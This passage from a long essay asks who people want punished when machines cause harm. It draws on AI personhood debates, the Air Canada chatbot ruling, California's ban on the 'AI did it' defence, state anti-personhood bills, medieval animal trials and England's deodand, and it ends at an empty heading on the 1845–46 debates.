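Giving AI systems their own assets and legal duties would remove this difficulty, but it might also protect the companies behind them. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of making some advanced robots "electronic persons". Bryson, Diamantis and Grant opposed it in *Of, For, and By the People*. They acknowledge that legal personhood for AI may have emotional or economic appeal, but conclude that the difficulty of holding such persons accountable outweighs any moral interests that personhood might protect. They also review earlier cases in which treating something as a legal person led to abuse or incoherence.

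Suppose the pharmacy model were a legal person and its developer gave it an account containing £50,000. The patient's family sues the model, wins, and collects whatever is in the account. The developer keeps its licence fees and argues that the family has already won its case against the responsible party. The developer also has less reason to spend money on testing, because a death can cost it at most £50,000.

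This shield depends on moving liability from the developer to the model. A legislature could instead add the model as another defendant and leave the developer fully liable, or require a much larger reserve. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) notes that some scholars and policymakers favour limited legal standing for AI in high-risk settings, partly because they think it would make liability easier to assign. Others expect such standing to become a fiction that protects the humans involved. Their fear seems reasonable, since the companies most affected would have strong reason to lobby for a small reserve and a complete transfer of liability.

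Pope Leo XIV raised the same concern on 30 October 2026, when he spoke to scientists and other experts at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he called machines tools, not persons, and quoted his own encyclical as saying that they have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He said that proposals to grant them rights or legal personhood risk obscuring human responsibility and leaving the injured "to confront a faceless entity", in the English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He asked for independent oversight, clear lines of accountability and remedies for harm.

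Leo was talking about responsibility in general, not punishment, but his remark about a faceless entity conflicts with Mulligan's view of what victims need. She thinks that someone hurt by a robot may be satisfied only by action against the robot. Leo thinks that a victim in court with a machine has no person to confront.

### When the company blames the machine

Companies have their own reasons to blame an AI system. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before he flew. When Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It also said he should have followed a link to the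 correct policy.

The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Moffatt had never asked anyone to punish the chatbot. It was the company that argued the chatbot was responsible, and it stood to save money if the tribunal agreed. The owner of the ship in Boston harbour benefited similarly when the jury blamed the rocks.

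The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the Air Canada case in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of a bill to rule out this kind of defence. The committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, so the bill was a precaution. The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

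The rule is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. When someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused them, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude this evidence. The Senate amended the text in September 2025 to clarify that defendants may present it.

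These exceptions do not solve the problem of harm that nobody could foresee, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had raised in its *AB 316* (2025). The new section does not change what the injured person has to prove. The developer of the pharmacy software could no longer argue that the AI did it, but it could still argue that nobody could have known the AI would do it, or that the pharmacist should have noticed. Since the section concerns lawsuits for harm to a plaintiff, it gives prosecutors no new crime to charge.

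### Laws against AI personhood

Other states have tried to make sure that no AI system can become a legal person in the first place. By June 2026 at least nine state legislatures had passed or considered such measures, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Their status at that time was as follows:

| State | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law enacted in 2022 |
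| North Dakota | Law enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Law enacted in 2024 |
| Oklahoma | Bill passed the House in March 2026, by 94 votes to 2 |
| Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee, Washington | Bills pending |

Ohio's bill is among the most detailed. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a summary for the state's legislators, it would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, running a business, owning property or bearing liability. Developers, manufacturers and owners would have to prioritize safety in design, and users could also be liable. The bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts should hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". If the bill became law, nobody in Ohio could sue or fine an AI system itself.

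Claggett's reason fits the prediction that the demand will fall on people, but legislators had other motives too. According to Straight Arrow News, in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, complained of people trying to marry AI companions and told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Utah's law denies personhood to bodies of water, land and plants as well as to AI, according to Fox News. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a study that draws on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, finds that legislators used genetics to decide what counts as a person, as they had already done in laws that treat embryos as people. The bans are therefore weak evidence of whom voters would want punished after a death.

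The article in The Regulatory Review criticizes such laws as premature and too categorical, because they close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. It notes that Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model, Claude, as "deeply uncertain". Someone could share that uncertainty and still want the company to pay for any harm, since a developer's liability need not depend on whether its model is conscious.

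### When the nearest worker takes the blame

Even when the demand falls on humans, it can fall on the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that designed it.

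The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona fits the description. An Uber test car hit her while it was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that usually needed no help, a task people do badly, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety procedures as well as her inattention.

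The pharmacist who approved the fatal prescription would be in a similar position. The chain might have installed the software so that each pharmacist could handle more prescriptions, leaving too little time to check the software's work. If the family sued, the pharmacist's signature would be the easiest evidence to find. California's new section would not stop the chain from blaming the pharmacist, because it allows a company to argue that another person was at fault. Laws that stop people from blaming the AI may also cause blame leakage, in which the blame moves to a victim, user or company, and it may not reach whoever could have prevented the harm.

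This matters for the prediction as well as for justice. If an angry public accepts the conviction of a driver or a pharmacist, the company may face little pressure to change its product. People might instead see that the worker is a scapegoat and stay angry, and they could then demand punishment for the company or, again, for the machine.

### Where the two views disagree

On both views, people will get angry with machines and courts will make companies pay. The views differ on the history and on what people want once there is a human to blame.

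One dispute is whether blaming animals and objects was aimed at the thing or at its owner. In Exodus, an ox that killed someone had to die even when its owner had done nothing wrong. Under an old Scottish rule that Holmes quotes, the Crown took a wild horse if it carried its rider into water against his will and he drowned, but had no claim to a tame horse that the rider had spurred into the water, because that horse was not at fault. Other evidence suggests that the owner was the target. Owners lost valuable property under most of these practices, and English officials usually preferred money to the animal. It would help to know whether courts and juries went easier on owners they thought careful, and whether they took as much trouble over worthless objects as over valuable ones.

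The two sides also need to explain why the practice of blaming animals and objects ended. People may have stopped believing that animals and objects could be guilty. If so, a machine that talks about its plans and apologises for its mistakes might revive the belief. Or people may have kept some of the old feeling but found better remedies, such as damages, insurance and safety inspections. In that case, the practice would be most likely to return where those remedies fail, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

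An experiment could test the last point. Danaher's retribution gap appears when no human deserves punishment, so we can't infer from it what people want when one does. Researchers could describe the pharmacy death to two groups and tell only one that a court had convicted the developer. If people mainly want a responsible human or company to answer for the harm, the group that heard about the conviction should be far less interested in punishing the AI than the other group. If Mulligan is right about the apparent cause of suffering, many in that group should still want something done to the AI.

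## What animal trials were for and why they ended

The animal trials of France and its neighbours are the best place to look for why people stopped punishing animals, because they lasted about five centuries and then largely ceased. But some of the most famous trials are among the worst documented.

### Two pig cases

*The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (Evans, 1906) gives the standard account of the sow of Falaise. In Evans's telling, the sow tore the face and arms of a child in 1386, and the child died. The town's court sentenced her to similar injuries, so the hangman maimed her head and forelegs, then hanged her, dressed in a man's clothes, in the public square. The hangman received ten sous and ten deniers, and a pair of new gloves as a sign that he bore no guilt. A church in the town had a fresco of the execution until about 1820, when it was whitewashed.

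On this account the case had a defendant, a sentence that matched the crime, and a public execution by a professional. Only the execution is documented. According to the historian Paul Friedland, whose findings the historian David Bell summarised in a letter to the London Review of Books, the only written source is a short receipt, first printed in 1764, in which the hangman acknowledged payment for executing a pig that had killed a three-month-old child. *Casting Justice Before Swine* (Gins, 2023) also finds no mention of clothes in the receipt. A court probably ordered the execution, since hangmen were not supposed to kill on their own authority, but no record of a hearing survives. The fresco is known only from written descriptions. Evans's frontispiece comes from an 1872 book whose illustrations he called "more or less fancy sketches".

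Later writers kept adding to the story. The review that prompted Bell's letter to the London Review of Books describes more than five hundred spectators and a sow dressed in breeches, a waistcoat and white gloves, but the only new glove in the receipt was for the hangman.

A much fuller record survives from Savigny, a lordship in Burgundy. Just before Christmas 1456, people there caught a sow and her six piglets with the body of a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. The case proceeded as follows:

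1. Officers of the lady of Savigny locked up all seven pigs, and her prosecutor brought the case.
2. A judge heard it on 10 January 1457, before nine named witnesses and several others.
3. He asked the pigs' owner, Jehan Bailly, three times whether there was any reason not to punish the sow. Bailly had nothing to say.
4. After consulting lawyers and the custom of Burgundy, the judge convicted the sow of murder and homicide.
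5. An executioner from Chalon-sur-Saône, about 60 kilometres away, took her on a cart to a tree and hanged her by the hind feet.

The judge treated the piglets differently. They had blood on them, but nobody could prove that they had eaten any of the boy. He offered to return them to Bailly in exchange for a guarantee that Bailly would bring them back if such proof emerged. Bailly refused to have anything to do with them, and about three weeks later the court awarded them to the lady of Savigny as ownerless property.

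Gins stresses that the court's test was whether the piglets had eaten human flesh, which would have made them unclean, although the second ruling does refer to the possibility that they were "culpable" of their mother's offence. If uncleanness was the real concern, the court spared the piglets because they were still fit to eat, and its decision was not the careful judgment about individual guilt that it resembles. He suspects that they were later roasted and eaten.

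The court's view of Bailly is also unclear. It named him as the defendant in its record and wrote that the boy died through his fault. Yet it executed the sow and neither jailed nor fined Bailly, who lost only his pigs.

Even this record is known only from a transcript published in 1829, and the original has not been found. One modern historian wrote that the sow confessed under torture, but Gins found no such confession in the transcript or in the books the historian cited.

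### The rats of Autun

The best-known proceeding against pests is dated to the early sixteenth century, though it may never have taken place. After rats ate the barley crop around Autun, in Burgundy, the local magistrates complained to the church court. The bishop's vicar summoned the rats and appointed a lawyer, Bartholomew Chassenée, to defend them.

When the rats failed to appear, Chassenée argued that a single summons could not have reached them all, because they lived in many villages. The court ordered a second summons, which priests read from the pulpit of every parish concerned. The rats still did not appear, and Chassenée then argued that the journey was long and that cats were lying in wait along the road. The law allowed a person to ignore a summons to a place he could not reach safely. Chassenée claimed the same right for the rats, but no judgment survives.

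Evans introduces this story with "It is said". It rests on the authority of the judge and historian Jacques Auguste de Thou, who was born in 1553, after Chassenée's death. Dinzelbacher (2002), in *Animal Trials*, suspects that later writers confused Chassenée's own cases with others he had only discussed. The story was also useful as an argument for giving heretics a hearing, whether or not it was true. In 1540 Chassenée was presiding over the high court of Provence when it considered exterminating the Waldensians, a Christian group condemned as heretics. A gentleman from Arles is supposed to have reminded him that he had once insisted on a fair hearing for rats.

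Chassenée certainly wrote a long legal treatise on the subject, published in 1531. The people of Beaune had asked the church court at Autun to excommunicate some insects, probably a kind of locust, and the court had agreed. Chassenée asked whether this was lawful, whether a court could summon animals, whether a lawyer could appear for them, and which court should hear the case.

He also had to answer the objection that animals cannot commit crimes because they have no reason. He replied that a court may act to prevent a harm even where it could not punish one already done, so he was defending something closer to an order to stop than to a punishment. This makes the proceedings against pests weaker evidence of retribution than the hanging of a sow.

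Proceedings as strange as the one at Autun did happen, and some left better records. In 1479 the bishop of Lausanne certified that he had heard the people of Bern's complaint against cockchafer grubs and the grubs' "answer". In 1520 a judge at Glurns, in the Tyrol, expelled field mice from the district but gave pregnant and very young mice a temporary reprieve. According to Dinzelbacher, the documents are still in the local archives.

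### How far to trust the catalogue

Evans built on the work of earlier collectors, including Carlo D'Addosio, who listed 144 prosecutions between 824 and 1845 that ended in an animal's execution or excommunication. Of these, 14 date from before 1400, 34 from the fifteenth century, 45 from the sixteenth, 43 from the seventeenth, seven from the eighteenth and one from the nineteenth. Evans's own list is longer, and Gins puts the total collected by scholars at over 200. More than a quarter of them concern pigs.

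These figures are weak evidence of how common the trials were. D'Addosio's list leaves out acquittals. Evans also counted cases in which a court put a man and an animal to death for having sex, where the main offender was human. Many courts kept poor registers or later lost them, and Evans thought the known cases were a very small share of the total.

Some of the known cases may not have been trials at all. In *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, Frank re-examines the sources for what many scholars regard as the first animal trial. In the usual version, a pig was convicted of eating a child at Fontenay-aux-Roses, near Paris, and burned in 1266 by order of the monks of Sainte-Geneviève. The source is an eighteenth-century history quoting a writer of about 1300. It says that a pig that had eaten a child was caught, and that it was burned in the *cour* at Fontenay in front of several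 named people.

*Cour* can mean a court of law or a courtyard, and Frank argues that the grammar requires a courtyard, roughly the village square. The abbey's steward, who mainly ran the estate, was in charge, and Frank compares him to a police chief putting down a dangerous animal. The villagers probably burned the pig because it had eaten human flesh and they thought it unclean. Frank cannot rule out a trial, but neither surviving version of the text contains a charge, a hearing or a verdict. The story spread because scholars writing in English, German and French copied it from one another. Frank wants historians to check the other cases in the same way, as Eva Schumann has already done for some early modern German reports, with disappointing results.

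Even without Fontenay, evidence of the practice goes back to 1283, when Philippe de Beaumanoir, who compiled the customs of the Beauvais region, complained about the punishment of animals. Account books from Burgundy and Normandy also contain many payments for jailing and hanging pigs, so the whole subject cannot be a later invention. In 1408 the jailer at Pont-de-l'Arche charged two deniers a day for a pig's food, the same as for a man's. A hangman's bill proves that an execution took place, but it doesn't show what sort of hearing came before it.

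### Rival explanations

Besides Evans, Dinzelbacher and Gins, the main contributors to the debate are the historian Esther Cohen, the legal scholar Paul Schiff Berman, and the economist Peter Leeson, who wrote about the proceedings against pests. Each explanation predicts different evidence in the records.

| Scholar | What the trials were for | What the records should then show |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | Revenge, by people too childish and superstitious to know better | Most trials in the earliest and least educated times |
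| Cohen | Bringing folk custom and popular ideas of justice into the courts | Regional variety, and pressure from ordinary people |
| Dinzelbacher | Showing that the authorities could keep order during a social crisis | More trials where and when the crisis was worst |
| Berman | Healing a community by giving it a story with a culprit | Ceremony even where it had no practical use |
| Leeson | Strengthening belief in the Church's powers so that people paid their tithes | Proceedings that suited the clergy, with appeals for tithes |
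| Gins | Confirming that humans rank above animals, and displaying a lord's power | Disputes over jurisdiction, and care to keep animals below human convicts |

The dates of the trials are strong evidence against Evans's account. Trials were most frequent between 1500 and 1700, well after the period he considered most barbarous. They were conducted by professional lawyers, approved by bishops and debated by university professors, not run by ignorant villagers. In 1621 the law faculty at Leipzig condemned a cow to death for killing a woman.

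A social crisis explains the trials only a little better. Dinzelbacher points to the economic decline that began in the later thirteenth century, followed by epidemics and unrest, and the trials began at about that time. But they peaked long after the Black Death. England also suffered from plague yet seems to have had no animal trials, and Dinzelbacher admits that the geography is a puzzle. Gins objects to the picture of medieval people as permanently anxious, because even severe disasters affect people's happiness only for a time.

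Dinzelbacher is more convincing on procedure. From the thirteenth century, courts increasingly prosecuted without waiting for a victim to complain. The same change later helped them pursue supposed witches. Once courts could start cases themselves, and an execution required a trial, trying a pig was only a small further change. This explains how the trials became possible, but not why anyone wanted them.

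Leeson's theory has some support in the documents. In 1516 the church court at Troyes gave insects six days to leave the vineyards and urged the local people to pay their tithes promptly and honestly. Chassenée agreed that paying tithes would make the curse more effective. The clergy could also simply wait, because insects usually move on once they have eaten the crop. The Church could take credit if the insects left and blame the parish's sins if they stayed.

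But Dinzelbacher finds that the proceedings began with petitions from communities that were losing their crops, so the clergy did not have to invent the demand. Cohen attributes the persistence of the proceedings mainly to popular pressure, which hired lawyers put into legal form, though theologians and jurists often objected. The tithe appeals may show only that priests took advantage of a frightened congregation. Comparing tithe payments in places with and without such proceedings would be a better test than the wording of a few orders.

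Money is an even weaker explanation for the secular trials. Beaumanoir blamed them on greedy lords, but they were expensive. In 1403, officials at Meulan, near Paris, spent 69 sous and 8 deniers on executing a sow, far more than a butcher would have charged to kill her. Bringing the executioner from Paris cost 54 sous of that.

When an animal destroyed property, the injured party sued its owner for compensation, according to Dinzelbacher. Courts executed animals for wounding or killing people, however, and most of the victims in the medieval secular cases were children. This suggests that the courts wanted to condemn a particularly shocking kind of death.

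A case from 1317 supports that reading. A horse had killed a man at Bondy, near Paris, and its owner hid it from the court. The judges made him pay a fine and the value of the horse, then had a figure of the horse dragged and hanged. The owner had already paid, and hanging a figure made nobody safer, but one would expect such a ceremony if Berman's theory were right. Whether it comforted anyone is unknown, since court records and hangmen's bills do not show how bereaved families felt. Gins doubts that courtrooms were soothing, especially for owners and parents who might come under suspicion themselves.

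The model horse could equally have been a display of power, and there is good evidence that lords cared about this. In three cases, the argument was about who had the right to kill an animal. In 1314 officers of the count of Valois hanged a bull that had killed a man at Moisy. A higher court later held that the bull had deserved to die but that the count had no jurisdiction there. Gins, in Popular Science's *In medieval France, murderous pigs faced trial and execution*, describes a pig that spent five years in jail while a lord sought the duke of Burgundy's permission to build a gallows. At Schweinfurt, in Germany, a hangman had to flee in 1576 after hanging a sow without a court order.

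Courts also took care to distinguish animals from people. Officials at the abbey of Moyenmoutier traditionally handed over condemned criminals naked. When they delivered a pig in 1572 with a rope around it, they recorded that this did not affect their right to deliver human convicts naked. Burgundian custom, however, grouped Jews with animals. A lord could confiscate and sell an ox or horse that had killed someone, but other beasts, and Jews, were to be hanged by the feet. Gins argues that hanging the sow of Savigny upside down marked her as a lower creature, and that the same punishment degraded Jews to the level of animals. The custom also supports Cohen's emphasis on local tradition, because hanging animals upside down seems to have been common only in Burgundy.

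Officials sometimes gave a simpler reason, which was deterrence. When Leiden executed a dog in 1595 for biting a child, officials wrote in the order that this would "deter all other dogs". Dinzelbacher takes such statements fairly seriously, although he questions how many dogs could have seen the execution. Other orders were warnings to owners.

No single explanation fits both the hanging of a sow and the cursing of weevils. Dinzelbacher combines six factors, and Gins compares looking for one cause to looking for a general theory of holes. The hangings of pigs and horses matter most for the question of whom people want to punish. Some of those courts blamed or fined owners, but the courts at Savigny and Bondy wanted to do something to the animal as well.

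### Why the trials stopped

The trials became rare in the eighteenth century. Four developments could have ended them, and the evidence for each is thin.

People may have come to accept that a crime requires a mind that animals lack. The London Review of Books describes the requirement of a guilty mind as developing gradually after the trials. But Ulpian had already made the argument in Rome, and Thomas Aquinas also denied that animals could be guilty. Beaumanoir repeated Ulpian's argument in 1283, adding that a beast cannot understand why it is being punished, and courts continued to try animals for more than four hundred years afterwards. According to Gins, intention had become essential to European criminal law from the twelfth century, so the trials grew up after that change.

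Courts could also care about intention and still assume that animals had it. In 1750 a French court sentenced a man to death for having sex with a donkey, but acquitted the donkey because she had not taken part willingly. The local prior and other leading residents had signed a statement that they had known her for four years and that she had always behaved well. Evans thought the statement was unique in the history of criminal trials. The case would be hard to explain if judges had simply stopped believing in animal minds.

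For most of the period, trained lawyers sustained the practice as they took control of criminal justice. A counsellor of the duke of Burgundy attended the hearing at Savigny, and the Parlement of Paris, the supreme court, upheld sentences against animals in 1575 and as late as 1726. Dinzelbacher thinks that the growth of courts and law faculties encouraged the trials because lawyers became overconfident about how much the law could control. They may have lost that confidence in the eighteenth century. Witch trials, which had also peaked in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, were disappearing too. The two declines may have had a common cause, but their similar timing is not enough to identify it.

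The Church's declining authority could explain the end of the proceedings against pests, which depended on belief in its curses. Bern, the best example, appealed to the bishop of Lausanne in the 1470s for help against cockchafer grubs. By 1666 the town was Protestant, and members of its church council reasoned that an ox had received no law and so could not sin by breaking one. Dinzelbacher says animal trials tended not to survive in Reformed countries.

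There are many exceptions, however. Leiden and Leipzig were both Protestant when they condemned the dog and the cow. In 1559 the Protestant ruler of Saxony commended a parson for putting sparrows under a ban, and Evans lists a prosecution of pests in Denmark as late as 1805. In Catholic Lucerne, people still sought the Church's help against pests after they stopped using trials to get it. In 1660 the inhabitants bought a papal curse against pests that required no legal proceedings, and from 1749 to 1798 the town held a yearly procession to drive out weevils.

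The last explanation is that authorities found it easier to control owners and kill dangerous animals without a hearing. This explanation fits pigs best. In 1567 a court at Senlis ordered the hanging of a sow that had killed a baby, and forbade residents to let such animals run loose, under threat of a fine or corporal punishment. In sixteenth-century Grenoble, the public executioner could kill any stray pig he found. Naples ordered its pigs out of the city in 1664, and had to repeat the order four years later. Fewer pigs in the streets would have meant fewer injured children, and therefore fewer trials.

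But these measures began while the trials were at their height, and the two coexisted for more than a century. Courts had also punished people long before then. The owner of the horse at Bondy paid a fine in 1317, and in 1499 a court near Chartres fined a couple eighteen francs because a pig had killed a child in their care. To show that regulation replaced the trials, historians would need to follow individual towns and see whether the hangings stopped once the streets were clear. Even that would not explain why the trials of weevils ended, since weevils had no owners to regulate.

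### Killing without a trial

People continued to kill dangerous animals after the trials ended. Officials in many countries can still have a dog put down after it mauls someone, and governments have banned whole breeds of dog and culled sharks after attacks. A dog's owner may be able to challenge the decision to put it down, but nobody charges the dog with a crime or appoints a lawyer for it.

Evans noted that people in his own day killed vicious bulls and sheep-killing dogs on the spot. He thought they did this mainly to prevent further harm, but that the killing was "not wholly free from the element of retributive justice", because it responded to something the animal had already done. This was only his impression. We can't infer the motive from the killing itself, because a dog that has killed a child is dangerous whether or not anyone hates it.

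The history shows that the trials ended, but it doesn't show that people stopped wanting to punish animals. The argument that animals lack reason had been familiar for centuries before then, so a change of mind about animals was probably not enough to end the trials. Cheaper and quicker ways of dealing with dangerous animals are a somewhat better explanation, at least for pigs, and people could have adopted them while remaining just as angry with the animal. Old court records can't show whether the wish to punish persisted, but it would help to ask people now whether they would want an animal killed even if it could never hurt anyone again.

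## Why England abolished the deodand

Historians still disagree about the end of the animal trials, partly because nobody ever announced it. The abolition of the deodand is better documented. It took effect on 1 September 1846, and in the eighteen months before that, judges, ministers and a working coroner told both Houses of Parliament what they thought was wrong with the deodand. They argued mostly about juries, railways and who should receive money when somebody died, and spent little time on whether a cart can be guilty.

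### How a jury found and valued a deodand

When someone died suddenly, a coroner investigated by summoning a jury of local men, who viewed the body, heard what the neighbours knew and decided how the death had happened. If they found a deodand, they put a value on it, and a sheriff or other official had to account for the money. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* gives the example of William Bonefaunt, a medieval Londoner who stood drunk at the top of a stair to relieve himself and fell to his death. The jurors blamed the stair, valued it at sixpence and recorded which sheriff was responsible for the money.

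Lawyers who wrote about deodands said that only movable property qualified, which ruled out buildings, and that it mattered a great deal whether the thing had been moving. Bonefaunt's stair fits neither rule well.

In February 1845, Lord Campbell, a former attorney general who led the campaign for abolition, explained the rule about motion to the House of Lords using the example of a wagon, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. If a man climbing up a stationary wagon slips from a wheel and dies, the Crown takes only that wheel. If the wagon is moving when he falls, the Crown takes the wagon, the horses and the load, because all of them were moving towards his death. Suppose the wheel is worth £1, the whole wagon £20, the horses £60 and the load £20. The owner would lose £1 if the wagon was stationary and £100 if it was moving, even if he had been equally careful both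 times.

Campbell cited several such cases. A ship was deodand if a man fell from it into fresh water, but not if he fell into the sea. A church bell that fell on someone was exempt because it was consecrated. If a rider fell into a river and a mill-wheel killed him downstream, the Crown took the horse and the wheel. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Lyndhurst, had found a worse case in a legal digest that morning. A cart overturned and threw a man under a passing hay wagon, and the Crown became entitled to both vehicles, all the horses and the hay.

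Campbell also said that the forfeiture was not a punishment for the owner. If somebody took Campbell's sword without permission and killed a man with it, Campbell would still lose the sword. If an owner's malice or gross negligence had caused the death, the crime was murder or manslaughter, and the law of deodand did not apply.

### Fault and sympathy

Jurors seem to have seen the matter differently. Few owners appealed against inquest verdicts, so judges had little chance to enforce the rules, and Kirton-Darling finds little sign that juries felt bound by them. He relies on the legal historian Anna Pervukhin, who argues that juries largely created the law of deodand. Judges and treatise writers then tried to find principles in many inconsistent verdicts.

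One of Pervukhin's examples is a rule that there was no deodand when a child under fourteen died in an accident involving something stationary. The jurist Staunford appears to have invented this rule by accident, after noticing a pattern in coroners' records. Pervukhin thinks the pattern arose because most children who died in accidents died at home, and jurors did not want to take property from grieving parents.

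Jurors could be lenient by blaming only a small part of the object or by setting a low value on it. When a fulling mill in Buckinghamshire killed William Wanter in 1377, the jury named only a moving part, worth three shillings, and the miller kept his mill. Butler also describes a shipman, Thomas Ballard, who was trying to untie a boat at Billingsgate in 1378 when the manure heap he was standing on collapsed and threw him into the Thames. The jurors found that the boat had not moved and blamed the bottom of the heap, which was worthless.

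Juries could also be severe. In 1336 a drunken seaman, Elias Ide, slipped while climbing down a rope from a ship's mast. The jury spared the ship but valued the rope at ten shillings, more than the price of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether the jurors meant to punish the shipmaster for failing to supervise his crew.

Kirton-Darling suspects something similar happened at Cauldwell, in Bedfordshire, in August 1272. William le Cupere had gone up the church to do some work when he saw two pigeons in the belfry. He climbed in after them and fell through an opening. The jury named the ladder he had used to go up, although it had nothing to do with the fall. According to the record, the prior of Cauldwell was also fined for taking the ladder without a warrant, and Kirton-Darling thinks the verdict may have been an informal punishment for unsafe premises. But the fine may mean only that the prior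 had taken back a ladder that now belonged to the king.

Medieval jurors rarely gave reasons, so these motives are guesses. But the overall pattern makes Pervukhin's case persuasive, because a jury that was only applying the rule about motion would not have valued a rope at the price of a cow.

Officials could also have a financial motive for declaring a deodand. In 1313 a servant, Simon Basil, drowned in a Cambridgeshire river while wearing a shirt into which his master, a merchant from Caen, had sewn £50. The bishop of Ely's bailiffs found the money during the inquest and declared it deodand, and it went to the bishop. The king ordered him to give it back. Butler treats the seizure as a plain abuse, but a reader commenting on the article partly defends the bailiffs, on the grounds that £50 in silver weighed about fifty pounds and could well have drowned Basil.

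Shipowners suffered most from the deodand. In 1377 the House of Commons complained that forfeitures had ruined many of them and asked the king to abolish the custom for ships. He replied that he would consider individual cases. The Commons tried again in 1381, warning that men were reluctant to build new vessels, and in 1399 they blamed the deodand for a shortage of flat-bottomed boats on the Thames and for the high price of food in London. These petitions failed. By keeping the deodand, the Crown could collect revenue and still look generous when it waived forfeitures for people it wanted to please.

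### The railway revival

In the traditional account, deodands faded away between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries and came back with the railways, but this gap may be partly an illusion. The historian T. Sutton found that deodands were numerous and valuable in eighteenth-century Yorkshire, and Pervukhin suggests that local people kept up the practice after officials stopped paying attention.

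The awards certainly grew. The first recorded railway deodand dates from April 1833, when three wagons of sand killed a girl named Jane Hazell. The jury declared one wagon and its sand the deodand and valued them at £2. In 1841 the *Monthly Law Magazine* reported that deodands had risen during the previous year to £500, then £800, then £2,000. A farm labourer at the time earned perhaps £25 a year.

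Kirton-Darling rejects the argument that juries had little choice but to set large sums because trains were valuable and the rule about motion covered the whole train. He argues that jurors could still pick out one wagon or choose a low figure, as they had for Jane Hazell. If he is right, juries set the large sums deliberately.

In 1840, a London jury imposed a deodand of £10 on a steam carriage because the jurors thought such vehicles too dangerous for ordinary roads, The Spectator reported. Thomas Wadeson had been steering the carriage, which belonged to the inventor Sir George Cayley, when it went out of control and ran into a silversmith's shop. Broken glass cut his leg, and he later died of the wound. The jury found the death accidental. It used the old deodand to express an opinion about a new technology rather than about that particular carriage, and Cayley was liable for the £10 as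 the owner.

The best-known railway case followed a crash near Sonning, in Berkshire, on Christmas Eve 1841. Earth slipped from the side of a cutting and derailed a Great Western goods train carrying thirty-seven passengers, mostly stonemasons with their wives. The passenger carriages were directly behind the engine, and the loaded goods wagons crushed them from behind. The Spectator reported eight dead the next day. Kirton-Darling gives nine, so one of the injured may have died later.

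The coroner was reluctant, but the jury imposed a deodand of £1,000, or £1,100 according to one historian, and attached "great blame" to the company for where it had put the passengers. *The Times* then reported that friends of the dead would get £100 each. A Mr Palmer, the lord of the manor, received petitions and wrote to the paper that the deodand might not be his to distribute. The railway's accounts show no payment to him, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

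Jurors at Sonning used the deodand on the train to penalise the company. Nobody seems to have thought that the carriages themselves deserved punishment. This supports the prediction that people want owners to answer for the harm their machines do. However, a jury in 1841 had no other way to penalise a company for an accident, so we cannot tell from the verdict what the jurors would have done if they had had other options.

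### The Queen's Bench

Railway companies usually sent a lawyer and at least one director to these inquests. If they lost, they could ask the Court of Queen's Bench to quash the inquisition, the written record of the jury's findings. Campbell told the Lords that for the past ten years the court had almost always done so. The Grand Junction company lost such a challenge in 1839, but in 1842 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Denman, struck down a deodand of £800.

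Many of the grounds were technical, but Campbell's speech explains a more fundamental one. If the jurors recorded that the company had been grossly negligent, they were describing manslaughter and should have returned that verdict against whoever was at fault. If they left the negligence out, the record contained no reason why anyone should be charged £1,000 for an accidental death. Negligence was therefore the only reason a jury had for imposing a large deodand, but the law did not let the jury use it.

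Thomas Wakley, a surgeon and MP who was also coroner for Middlesex, tried to make a deodand that would survive a legal challenge. After a fatal accident on the London and Birmingham Railway, a jury imposed a deodand of £2,000 because it learned that the company had kept on one of the men responsible after earlier gross offences. Wakley expected a challenge. He told the Commons in July 1846, in a speech recorded in Hansard, that he had solicitors draft the inquisition (the formal record of the jury's findings), sent it to another lawyer, and then had the Attorney General revise it. He still worried that the judges would dismiss it as a medical man's work, so he paid for another opinion from Serjeant Stephen, an eminent barrister. Stephen changed nothing and said that it would "hold water", but the Queen's Bench threw it out.

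### The debates of 1845 and 1846

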